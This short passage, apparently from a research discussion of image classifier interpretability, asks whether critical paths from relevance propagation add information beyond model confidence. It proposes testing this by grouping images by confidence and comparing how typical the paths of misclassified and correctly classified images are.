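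An image's critical path might add information beyond the model's confidence, but it could also repeat the same information, since relevance propagation starts from the predicted class's score. Researchers could test this by grouping unaltered images by confidence and checking whether the misclassified images in each group have less typical paths than the correctly classified ones.
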